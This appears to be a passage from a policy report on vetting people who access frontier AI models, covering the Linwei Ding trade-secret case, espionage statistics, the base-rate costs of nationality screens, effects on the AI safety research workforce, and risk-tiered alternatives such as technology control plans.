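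Google suspended his access later that month, after someone outside the company told it about a presentation he had given in Beijing. The FBI searched his house the day before his one-way flight to China. The trial testimony suggests that Google needed the tip to detect the theft, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting it.

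In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had later decided to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone.

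On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, less one day. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

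### Which screens would have stopped him?

Export law's nationality test would not have stopped Ding. He became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint, so the law counted him as a US person when the thefts began. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him and every other green-card holder, but it would be illegal for most company jobs.

A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing wrong either. Ding had a good CV and a nine-year history in the United States, and according to the trial evidence, he first talked to a recruiter in China in August 2020. A later review of his foreign contacts might have helped, but only if he had answered honestly or someone had checked his answers.

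Ding's behaviour was a clearer warning sign than his background. His laptop was connecting from China while his badge registered in California, and nobody at Google compared the two. But Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, so an investigator has to find the few illicit transfers among millions of legitimate ones. Ding's method of copying also removed the labels that the software looks for.

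The export-law test would also have admitted the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of planting a recording device. No check on staff could have helped in a third case, reported by the New York Times in 2024, in which a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions.

### What convicted spies have in common

These cases are too few for statistics, but the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has a much larger collection. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 Americans who committed espionage or related crimes, of whom 138 held a security clearance when they began. A high number would be expected even if clearances were useful, since people with clearances have the secrets that foreign governments want. But all 138 had passed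 an investigation that either missed something or took place before there was anything to find.

Some spies were recruited before they got their access. Ana Montes received intelligence training in Cuba in 1985, including practice polygraph tests, and later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. She passed secrets to Cuba for 17 years. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, had also agreed to spy for Cuba first, and the Cubans told him to look for a job with access to classified information.

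Others changed after they were cleared. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. The rules required him to report the relationship, but he gave a man's name instead of hers.

Among the 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, money was the only or main motive for 37 per cent and divided loyalties for 35 per cent. Herbig's coders had to infer motives from published accounts, so these shares are approximate, but they suggest that clearance adjudicators are right to look at finances and foreign ties. Coercion was the main motive for five people who began before 1980 and for nobody who began later.

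The PERSEREC database covers only American citizens, so it can't show whether foreigners are more likely to spy. In the 2008 edition of the study, 65 per cent of the spies were native-born, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, counted 1,485 people identified as having spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born and 583 native-born. In an average year, about 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born residents was an identified spy, about six times the native-born rate of 1 in 13.1 million. The Cato Institute puts the rate for people born in China at about 1 in 404,000, which is 32 times the native-born rate.

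This is the best statistical evidence for treating nationality as a sign of risk, but the cases counted don't closely resemble theft from AI companies. More than half were violations of arms export law. Mexico is the second most common foreign country of birth, after China, largely because Mexicans sold weapons to drug cartels. Companies were the victims in 16.3 per cent of cases and universities in 0.3 per cent.

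Birthplace also differs from nationality, since many people born in China are now American citizens. Of the 1,485 spies, 184 were born in China and 276 worked for it, so at least 92 of China's spies, or a third, were born elsewhere.

### Why convictions are a biased sample

Both collections leave out the spies nobody has caught, who are probably better at spying. Nowrasteh suggests that many of China's spies are experts in their own professions but amateurs at espionage, and that investigators catch a lot of them because they make mistakes. Ding publicly advertised his access to Google's technology, and a professional spy who copied the same files but kept quiet might still be working there.

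Where investigators look also affects the count. During the China Initiative, prosecutors looked hardest at people with links to China. If the FBI examines one group twice as closely as another, it will find more spies in that group even if spies are equally common in both.

*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may have been innocent, compared with 11 per cent of defendants with Western names. It warns that a defendant who is not convicted may still be guilty, and that some of the disparity in charges could reflect real differences in who commits these crimes.

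Classified records also include cases that the government hasn't made public, according to an earlier PERSEREC study quoted by History News Network.

Screening itself also biases the data on who spies. American citizens hold nearly all US clearances, so nearly everyone who betrays classified information is a citizen. The large number of spies who were cleared Americans, which critics of nationality rules sometimes cite, is therefore not evidence of what foreigners would have done with the same access.

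Extra scrutiny of Chinese scientists makes their rate look too high, while professional spies who were never caught could make it look too low. Nobody knows the size of either error, so the 32-fold difference could be far from the true one.

### The base-rate problem

Even a good test works badly when almost nobody has what it tests for. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, showed this in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. The report describes a hypothetical agency that gives a fairly accurate polygraph test to all 10,000 of its employees, 10 of whom are spies.

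The agency has to decide how suspicious a result must be before an employee fails. If it sets the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 innocent people also fail, and the agency has no easy way to find the spies among the 1,606 suspects. If it sets the threshold high enough that only 39 innocent people fail, it catches just 2 spies and clears the other 8.

The general formula needs three numbers. Let *p* be the share of people who are spies, *s* the share of spies whom the test flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is then:

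*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the first version of the polygraph example, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16. The result is 0.005, or one spy for every 200 people who fail. It is this low mainly because *p* is so small. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies, more than a third of the people who failed the same test would be spies.

The same formula works for nationality. Suppose 10,000 people have access to an AI company's models, 2,000 of them were born in China, and 10 of the 10,000 spy for China. In Nowrasteh's count, at most two-thirds of China's spies were born there. If that share held at the company, excluding everyone born in China would stop at most 7 of the 10 spies.

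| Test applied to 10,000 people, 10 of them spies | Spies stopped | Innocent people flagged or excluded | Innocent people per spy stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, low threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Polygraph, high threshold | 2 | 39 | 20 |
| Exclusion by Chinese birth | 7 at most | 1,993 or more | 285 or more |

The company's numbers are invented, and a different workforce would give different results. An employer that used the polygraph could interview the people who failed and clear most of them, but under a nationality rule, the 1,993 innocent people lose their access and can't do anything to get it back.

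A rule based on citizenship or immigration status would exclude fewer innocent people, because many Chinese-born staff would have green cards or American passports. It would also stop fewer spies, since someone in Ding's position would pass.

The real value of *p* at an AI company is unknown. At the Cato rate, a company with 2,000 Chinese-born employees would have one identified spy about every 200 years. Frontier laboratories are much more attractive targets than the average American workplace, so their rate is surely higher. If it were 100 times higher, the same company would have one identified spy about every two years.

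### Is one theft worth 285 exclusions?

Supporters of nationality screens can accept this arithmetic and still favour them. A company can replace an employee, but it can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Excluding 285 innocent people to stop one spy makes sense if the theft would do more than 285 times as much damage as losing one of those people, and the theft of a frontier model's weights might do that much.

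There is some historical evidence that a few thefts can matter a great deal. Nowrasteh cites a study in which the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson estimated that, without East Germany's industrial spying in the West, its productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. Most of the gain came from a small number of valuable secrets.

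Eventually East German industry fell too far behind to use what the spies sent. One of them asked his case officer, "I'm giving you the best technology available, why can't you use it?" But stolen weights would be easier to use than a stolen factory design, because a thief with enough chips can run the model.

The main weakness in this argument is that a government has other ways to get the weights. It can recruit an American, or hack the company from abroad without an insider. Herbig thought that theft across computer networks might even make spies obsolete. If a government that lost its insider still succeeded by another route four times out of five, the company would be excluding about 1,425 innocent people for each theft it actually prevented. The case for a nationality rule is therefore stronger at companies that have already secured their computers well.

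### Coercion, missing records and lost expertise

Supporters also argue that a hostile state can force its citizens to help it spy. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services, and the authorities can threaten relatives at home. A researcher could be honest when she is hired and come under this pressure later, which no background check can predict.

PERSEREC's data suggest that coercion is rare, but they cover American citizens, most of whom a foreign government couldn't easily threaten. They are weaker evidence about a Chinese postdoc whose parents live in Chengdu. Screening by nationality is a crude way to identify people like her, however, because it misses naturalised citizens with the same ties, whom the GATE Act would also miss, and excludes Chinese citizens who have no close family left in China.

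The known cases also involve rewards more often than threats. Ding seems to have wanted to be a successful entrepreneur, and he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. Such programmes can tempt Americans too, such as Charles Lieber, who signed a contract with one.

Missing records are a more practical problem. An American investigator can interview an applicant's neighbours in Ohio but not in Shanghai, and may not be able to trust a foreign police certificate. This is a good reason to be careful with recent arrivals, but a poor one for excluding a Chinese citizen who has lived in Boston since she was 18 while admitting an American who has spent the past 20 years in Shanghai. Even complete records don't guarantee that screening will find a spy, as the cases of Montes and Myers showed.

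Opponents of exclusion also argue that it can help the countries it is meant to guard against. Their usual example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had studied in the United States and worked on its military projects. Officials withdrew his clearance in 1950 because they suspected he was a communist. He left for China in 1955 and helped to develop its first satellite and intercontinental ballistic missile. One of Ding's colleagues compared the group's difficulties to Qian's while they were travelling around China to raise money.

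Qian's case shows that excluding a researcher can harm security as well as science. If an excluded researcher takes her skills to a rival laboratory in China, she may help it more than she could have by stealing a few files. But one famous scientist's case doesn't show what usually happens, and Qian left after five years of official suspicion and restrictions, which was much worse treatment than being refused access to a model.

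Nowrasteh weighed some of these costs and concluded that the danger from foreign-born spies didn't justify a ban on travel and immigration from China, though he supported continuing to exclude individuals who pose a threat. A ban on entering the country costs far more than a ban on access to one company's models, so his conclusion doesn't settle whether the narrower ban is justified.

### What nobody can measure

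Screening may also work by discouraging spies from applying. A foreign intelligence service that expects a careful check might not risk sending a good agent, so the most effective screen could catch no spies.

The little evidence available suggests that many spies are hard to discourage. Since 1990, more than one in five Americans in the PERSEREC data whose first step is known began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies spies are most likely to contact. Ding told a colleague in China that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time, but he went back within weeks.

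Herbig found that 37 per cent of the Americans who began spying before 1980 kept it up for at least five years, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1990. Better security could explain the drop, but so could the end of the Cold War and improved electronic surveillance. The data also stop in 2015, so they omit anyone who began in 2005, for example, and was still undetected by then.

Punishment might also deter people. Ding's lawyers argued that the publicity and the end of his career were enough to discourage others, while Chhabria thought deterrence was one reason to send him to prison. Neither could identify a group of engineers who had considered stealing and decided against it.

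Measuring how well a screen works requires knowing how many spies applied, how many got through and how many stayed away. An agency could learn something about how many get through by sending in test applicants with false histories to see whether its investigators notice. It can't learn much from its refusals, because it rarely finds out whether anyone it turned away was a spy.

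## How screening changes who does safety research

The amount of research that screening prevents depends on who would otherwise have done it. People from abroad do much of the leading AI research in the United States, but writers often quote old or mislabelled figures for their share, and these figures don't show who is legally a foreign person.

### Where AI researchers in the United States come from

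*Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. CSET made three lists of 100 authors with US affiliations, ranked by the number of AI papers they published between 2010 and 2021, by citations, and by a measure that combines the two. The lists contained 217 different people. CSET searched their CVs and online profiles and found that at least 152 came from abroad or had studied there, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

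Most of the 217 were late in their careers or had retired by 2022, and CSET thinks most of the foreigners arrived before 2010. Many have therefore had time to become citizens, though CSET didn't establish anyone's legal status. Just Security presents the 70 per cent as the figure for July 2023, which makes it sound like a count of the current workforce.

Authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, are a younger group. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, studied them in 2019 and 2022, and The Economist applied its method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025. All three counts infer origin from the country of a person's first degree. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 results. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that Chinese and American graduates together made up 75 per cent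 of top researchers at US institutions in 2022, and VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* gives each group's share.

| NeurIPS authors at US institutions | First degree from China | First degree from the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27% | 31% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 38% | 37% | VnExpress, from MacroPolo |
| 2025 | About 35% | About 35% | The Economist |

A first degree is an imperfect guide to origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* describes an OpenAI engineer who grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley. This method would count him as American. The conference may also be unrepresentative, because frontier companies now publish less of their work. The Economist looked at 483 people whom OpenAI credited on GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the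 list included marketing and design staff.

Some published figures on where AI researchers work are wrong. Just Security credits MacroPolo with finding that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. The same number appears on a website presented as version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. The website also puts the share of China's top AI graduates who still work in China at only 11 per cent, but The Economist found that it was 68 per cent in 2025. The 11 per cent seems to be a mislabelled figure from 2019, when it was the share of all top researchers, of any origin, who worked in China.

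None of these datasets separates safety researchers from other AI researchers. Safety teams recruit from many of the same universities, so their make-up may be similar, but that is an assumption.

### Foreign-born researchers and foreign persons

Many foreign-born researchers can pass a nationality screen. The Association of American Universities cites a 2022 finding that more than half of science and engineering doctorate holders in US defence-related industries were born abroad. Many jobs in those industries require at least a green card, so a large share of these people have presumably obtained one or become citizens.

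Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded by American universities, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025). Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, says they earn the majority, perhaps because he counts different fields. Either way, a rule that admits only citizens would exclude about half of new PhDs in AI-relevant fields when they graduate.

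How long an immigrant researcher remains a foreign person under export law depends on the queue for green cards. CSET reports that a Chinese professional with an advanced degree had to wait about four years for one common type of employment-based green card. Indians whose applications the government reviewed in November 2022 had already waited at least 11 years. Arjun, the invented Indian engineer, could therefore remain a foreign person long after a Chinese colleague who arrived with him had ceased to be one, although officials worry far more about espionage by China.

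Most established researchers stay in the US. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-educated authors in the 2019 sample who were then at US institutions, and found that 87 were still there in 2025. Ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. These figures don't suggest a mass departure, even though the group had lived through the China Initiative and the pandemic. But the ten who left included the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

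The larger change is among researchers who never move to the United States. About a third of NeurIPS authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees had stayed in China in 2019, rising to just over two-thirds in 2025. Better universities and generous salaries in China explain some of the increase, as do visa problems and funding cuts in the United States. Nobody has worked out how much of it, if any, is due to screening for access to models.

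### What happens to 100 researchers

Suppose 100 people in the United States are qualified for a safety project that requires a security clearance, and none of them holds a clearance yet. To take part, a person must be a citizen, be willing to apply, get a decision in time for it to be useful, and be approved. The numbers below are assumed for illustration, so the result is not an estimate of how many researchers any real rule excludes.

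- **Citizenship, 35 to 60 per cent.** About 35 per cent of recent NeurIPS authors at US institutions have an American first degree, and some of the others have since become citizens.
- **Willingness, 60 to 90 per cent.** No survey has asked safety researchers about this. Kraus cites one of international students who planned to finish a PhD and stay, in which 49 per cent said they definitely or probably wouldn't have come if their visas had been limited to four years. Most American citizens have less to fear from a form, so the range here is more optimistic.
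- **A decision in time, 20 to 80 per cent.** A two-year project can wait for most applicants, while a project that lasts a few months can't.
- **Approval, 90 to 99 per cent.** Published denial rates are low.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | People left, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 35% | 45% | 60% | 45 |
| Willing to apply | 60% | 75% | 90% | 34 |
| Decision in time | 20% | 50% | 80% | 17 |
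| Approved | 90% | 95% | 99% | 16 |
| **Left at the end, out of 100** | **4** | **16** | **43** | |

In the middle case, the citizenship rule removes 55 people and the adjudicators reject only one. These counts overstate the rule's relative effect, because it applies to all 100 people while adjudication applies to only 17. Removing one step at a time gives a fairer comparison. With every step in place, 16 people get through. About 36 would get through without the citizenship rule, 32 if every decision came in time, 21 if everyone were willing to apply, and 17 if the agency approved every applicant.

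If permanent residents are also eligible, the share who meet the nationality rule rises to 60 per cent in the middle case (range 50 to 75), and the number of researchers left at the end rises from 16 to 21 (range 5 to 53). Delay then becomes the largest obstacle, because removing it would raise the total to 43, while dropping the remaining nationality rule would raise it only to 36.

Delay and citizenship are the two main obstacles, and which matters more depends on the assumptions. If only 20 per cent of decisions came in time, delay would matter more, even under a citizens-only rule.

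The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but a naturalised citizen with parents in China may be less willing to apply, may wait longer for an answer and may be more likely to be denied. The researchers who get through would then be less varied than one would expect from the totals.

A project with ten places could still fill them from the 16 people left after screening, but it would have fewer candidates to choose from. If the screen has nothing to do with ability, the most able of the original 100 has a 16 per cent chance of being among those left. This matters more when the work needs rare skills. Many people can run a standard set of test questions, but perhaps only a few know both how to culture a virus and how to fine-tune a model.

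### Waiting times and the life of a frontier model

Screening delays matter more because newer models quickly overtake frontier ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

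A contractor's Top Secret clearance takes 243 days. If Lin Yue applied on the day a new model took the lead, the lead would typically change hands about five times before she could start work. The Energy Department recommends allowing 45 days for a foreign visitor's record check, which is still most of the time a model typically holds the lead.

This comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. Lin has to wait only once, and can then work on later models for as long as she keeps her clearance and her job. Models also remain in use after more capable ones are released, and a weakness in one may well exist in its successor.

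A lead on the index can also be tiny. Epoch scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, with a margin of error many times larger than the gap. Fable 5 was the model the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026, so the model a government considers most dangerous isn't necessarily the one that tops a general index.

Screening delays do the most harm to newcomers to the field and to people an organisation needs for one particular test. Pre-deployment testing can be so short that an organisation has to rely on people who have already been screened. This favours those who did similar work last year and makes it hard to bring in, for example, a virologist when an early result looks strange.

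### Changes in topics and perspectives

Counting the people excluded by screening doesn't show which research questions go unstudied. In this section, an effect is "measured" if someone has counted it, "inferred" if it follows from known rules or figures, and "conjectured" if it is plausible but untested.

The effect of screening on which safety topics researchers study is inferred, because no company has published how many staff it has moved to other work because of screening. According to Just Security, companies may have to keep Chinese nationals without green cards out of some weapons-related evaluations. If they do, they will have the fewest people to choose from when testing the most dangerous abilities. Just Security adds that a cybersecurity evaluation of an unreleased model could also release controlled information to whoever runs it.

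Students may also avoid these subjects before anyone excludes them, though this is conjecture. Li and colleagues found that many scientists with Chinese collaborators changed topics after 2018, but their study didn't cover AI safety. A Chinese doctoral student who wants to work at an American laboratory has an obvious reason to choose interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, over biological risk.

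The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. This is a single case, but it shows that a university under pressure can turn people away years before they would have applied for access to a model.

Screening researchers for foreign contacts can affect Americans as well. In CSET's data, 82 of the 217 leading researchers, or 38 per cent, had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2021. Such screening probably discourages some of this collaboration, so safety researchers could lose contact with the people who build and test Chinese models.

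Screening may leave safety teams with testers who can read fewer languages, though this is conjecture. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language, and a tester who can't read the answer can't judge whether it would work. People who grew up speaking Chinese, Russian or Persian are more likely than others to be foreign citizens or to have relatives in countries that worry adjudicators. But the United States has millions of citizens who speak other languages, and its intelligence agencies have long recruited cleared linguists. A company could also have a translator check answers, although a translator may not notice that a chemical procedure is missing a step.

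Nationality screening may exclude testers with useful outside perspectives. A tester from Nairobi, for example, might think of a way to misuse mobile payments that would not occur to a team in San Francisco. No study seems to have compared what mixed-nationality and all-American teams find in the same model.

### Concentration, independence and replication

AI research was concentrated before anyone screened for access to frontier models. In CSET's study, 62 per cent of the leading researchers worked at ten institutions, and Google and Microsoft employed about a quarter. Judging from the rules, screening probably adds to this concentration, because a clearance requires a sponsor and the AI companies' strongest cybersecurity programmes accept only organisations. A large contractor can also spread the cost of security staff and locked rooms over many projects, which a team of four can't do.

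Concentrating access in large institutions may waste money as well as talent. CSET cites a study of research grants in which less prestigious institutions produced 65 per cent more publications per dollar than prestigious ones. Grants differ from model access, and publication counts are a crude measure of value, but the result gives reason to doubt that the largest institutions always make the best use of scarce access.

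A researcher also becomes dependent on whoever can withdraw her access. She may find that a company's model is dangerous, which could hurt its sales, or that a government agency's test is worthless, which could embarrass the agency. She may soften such findings even if no one threatens her, because she knows that her next project requires their permission. No one has shown that a safety evaluator has done this, so the effect on published results is conjecture.

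The risk to researchers of giving unwelcome advice is better documented. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, later advised the US government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance after a hearing that examined this advice along with his past Communist associations. Security officials had legitimate questions about those associations, but other advisers who watched the case could reasonably conclude that unwelcome advice was risky.

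It can be inferred that screening makes results harder to replicate, because other teams need the same access to check them. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten outside teams can use a model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of trying to repeat a particular experiment. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If only two teams have access, it falls to 36 per cent. A company could offset this loss by paying a second team to repeat important tests. Otherwise, an error in a widely quoted evaluation could go uncorrected until the company withdraws the model, after which no outside team can check it.

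### The atomic fellowships of 1949

Five years before Oppenheimer lost his clearance, he took part in a dispute about researchers who had no access to secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, was paying for science fellowships. Oppenheimer (1949) explains in *A Letter to Senator McMahon* that the commission had asked the National Research Council to choose the fellows by the council's traditional methods. The commission checked a fellow's loyalty only if the work involved restricted data.

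On 12 May 1949 Congressman W. Sterling Cole accused one of the fellows, Hans Freistadt, of being a Communist. Freistadt was a 23-year-old naturalised American, born in Austria. Time magazine reported that he had received $1,600 to study general relativity at the University of North Carolina. The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position* reported that he told a congressional committee he was a Communist and lost his teaching job.

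Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held four days of hearings that month and considered having the FBI clear every applicant, according to its record, *Atomic Energy Commission Fellowship Program* (1949). One congressman asked the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, whether he would keep a Communist in school at the government's expense. "I would," Lilienthal replied, according to Time. Oppenheimer wrote to the committee's chairman that the issue lacked the "grave and often tragic aspects" of security on secret work, and that they could deal with it unequivocally.

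Senator Joseph O'Mahoney then proposed an amendment that would require loyalty clearance for all fellows. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out in its newsletter that the law already required a full investigation of anyone who would see secret atomic information, so the amendment could affect only fellows who wouldn't see any. The amendment also referred to loyalty and didn't mention national security.

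The scientists' federation (FAS) opposed the amendment, but it also advised the commission on what to do if it became law. FAS recommended limiting the fellowships to people who needed classified information and, if legally possible, leaving existing fellows alone, since they had accepted their awards without agreeing to an investigation. Limiting the fellowships would have spared students like Freistadt an FBI file, but it would also have ended the scheme that supported them. In 1950 the federation fought a similar proposal for the planned National Science Foundation, under which the FBI would have certified loyalty as well as investigated it. FAS objected that the proposal would automatically class anyone who had belonged to a suspect organisation as disloyal.

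The dispute is good evidence that lawmakers may extend a screen from secret work to open work after one embarrassing case, and that scientists may prefer a smaller programme to a screened one. It doesn't show how many physicists gave up research. The comparison with frontier models is also inexact, because a check on access to an unclassified model with its safeguards off has a security purpose that the check on Freistadt lacked. Such a model might help someone attack a hospital's computers, whereas nobody could do much harm with a fellowship in general relativity.

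### When a screen brings more people in

The case for screening is strongest for work that couldn't happen without it, such as classified tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons. For that work, having 16 cleared researchers is better than having none. A cleared evaluator can also learn where a classified threshold lies and design a test that clearly shows whether a model is above or below it, which an outsider could do only by luck.

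Screening may also lead companies to share more. A company that knows nothing about an applicant has little reason to offer her a model with reduced safeguards, and it may refuse everyone its staff don't already know. The calculation above assumed that all 100 people would have had access without a screen. If the company would otherwise have admitted only five people its staff knew, a screen that let in 16 would more than triple the number with access.

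Checks on applicants may have led companies to give more access through their cybersecurity programmes, but nobody has measured how much access they would have given without the checks, so the size of the effect is a conjecture. The effect should be larger for an unknown researcher with good papers than for a well-known professor, whom the company might have trusted anyway. Foreign researchers can benefit from a background check, which gives them a way to earn a company's trust, but not from a citizens-only rule.

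Research that requires a clearance adds more to the government's knowledge than to what researchers share. A researcher who tests a model against classified weapons data may be unable to publish her result, her method or even why she thought the test was important. Officials can act on her findings, and the model's developer may fix the problem, but a university group studying the same weakness in an open-weight model might spend a year looking for something she has already found.

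## Vetting by risk instead of nationality

The main alternative to a nationality screen is to vet people according to the harm they could do with the access they want. Someone who only sends questions to a released model needs little vetting, while an engineer who can copy the weights needs a lot. Citizenship can still count as one sign of possible foreign pressure, but it doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

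Just Security recommends that every frontier laboratory whose foreign staff might access controlled information adopt a technology control plan. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used these plans for decades. Their experience shows that companies can work under such plans, but it doesn't show how many thefts the plans have prevented.

### What a technology control plan contains

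BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

Management commitment means that senior people take responsibility for the plan and fund it, even when it slows the company down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. A person familiar with the matter said that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

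Some AI companies use physical security to restrict who can enter parts of their offices. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, describes turnstiles and separate areas for public and private meetings at OpenAI. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

To protect information, most industries log who opened which file. But an AI model can produce controlled information that isn't stored in any file, so Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The logs should probably cover everyday office tools too. Prosecutors allege that the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

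Training teaches employees to recognise approaches from possible spies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes an OpenAI scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and keeps asking about work.

Self-evaluation means testing whether the plan works. At Google, nobody compared Linwei Ding's badge records with the location of his laptop. An auditor could test for this kind of gap by swiping in the badge of an employee who is abroad and seeing whether anyone notices.

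### Tiers of personnel screening

Just Security proposes that personnel screening, the remaining element, should become stricter as an employee's access becomes more dangerous.

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status, and government lists of restricted people and organisations |
| Query unreleased models, or run weapons-related or cyber evaluations | A deeper review of contacts with certain countries |
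| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, which for the most sensitive roles could adapt the government's clearance guidelines and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, with 2,400 in the lowest access tier, 570 in the middle tier and 30 in the top tier. If the checks take half an hour, 10 hours and 100 hours per person, vetting takes 9,900 hours in total. Giving everyone the top check would take 300,000 hours, and thousands of people with no dangerous access would have to answer questions about their debts and relatives. These numbers are invented, but the saving will be large at any company where few people can access the model weights.

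Even the lowest tier has to verify the applicant's identity. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and that it expected this to continue. A spy with a convincing American identity would pass a nationality screen. Anthropic also warned that foreign states could pressure employees after they join, and it has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that monitor its staff.

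The tiers are based on access to models, so they could miss some insiders. Ding stole documents about chips and software, not weights, so a company that ranked jobs only by model access might have given him a light check. The engineer in the OpenAI case allegedly targeted a conference room. A careful company would therefore also grade access to chip designs, research plans and executives' meetings. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that the case led researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can access.

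*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes a stricter system that grades the model instead of the job. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Models would be classed as high-risk based on abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making. Their staff would need federal vetting and a clearance, and the government would treat the models as state secrets. Arnold argues that a commercial company can't be expected to defend itself against a hostile state. But US clearances normally require citizenship, so unless the government changed that rule, the system would bring back the nationality bar for the models that most need safety research.

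### The substantive-contacts test

The questions in the middle tier come from section 126.18 of ITAR, the US rules on weapons technology. The section covers foreign organisations that have US approval to receive this technology and employ people of other nationalities. For example, a British defence firm might want to show American technical data to an engineer who isn't British.

Under this section, the firm can rely on a clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must screen the engineer for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions, which include China and Russia. Just Security lists the signs:

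- regular travel to those countries;
- continuing contact with their agents or nationals;
- continuing business or financial ties there;
- other conduct that suggests she might pass the technology on.

Just Security stresses that nationality alone doesn't prohibit access under this rule. But the regulation presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in these countries poses a risk of diversion, unless the State Department decides otherwise. A Chinese engineer in Manchester who regularly visits and calls her parents in China could fail the test even if nobody has ever asked her for secret information.

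An American laboratory can't use section 126.18 to show weapons data to its own Chinese staff, because the exemption is for foreign recipients. But it can use the section's questions in its internal vetting without the presumption. A reviewer could ask what an employee's contact does for a living and whether that person could pressure the employee.

A good result on this test doesn't replace a licence where export law requires one. Just Security argues that a well-designed plan limits the licensing problem to a few roles, so most foreign employees can continue their work.

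### Personnel measures in the RAND and SL5 standards

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, while Level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Level 3 is the first to cover insiders. RAND recommends that companies set up a programme to detect insider threats and authorise fewer people to access the weights.

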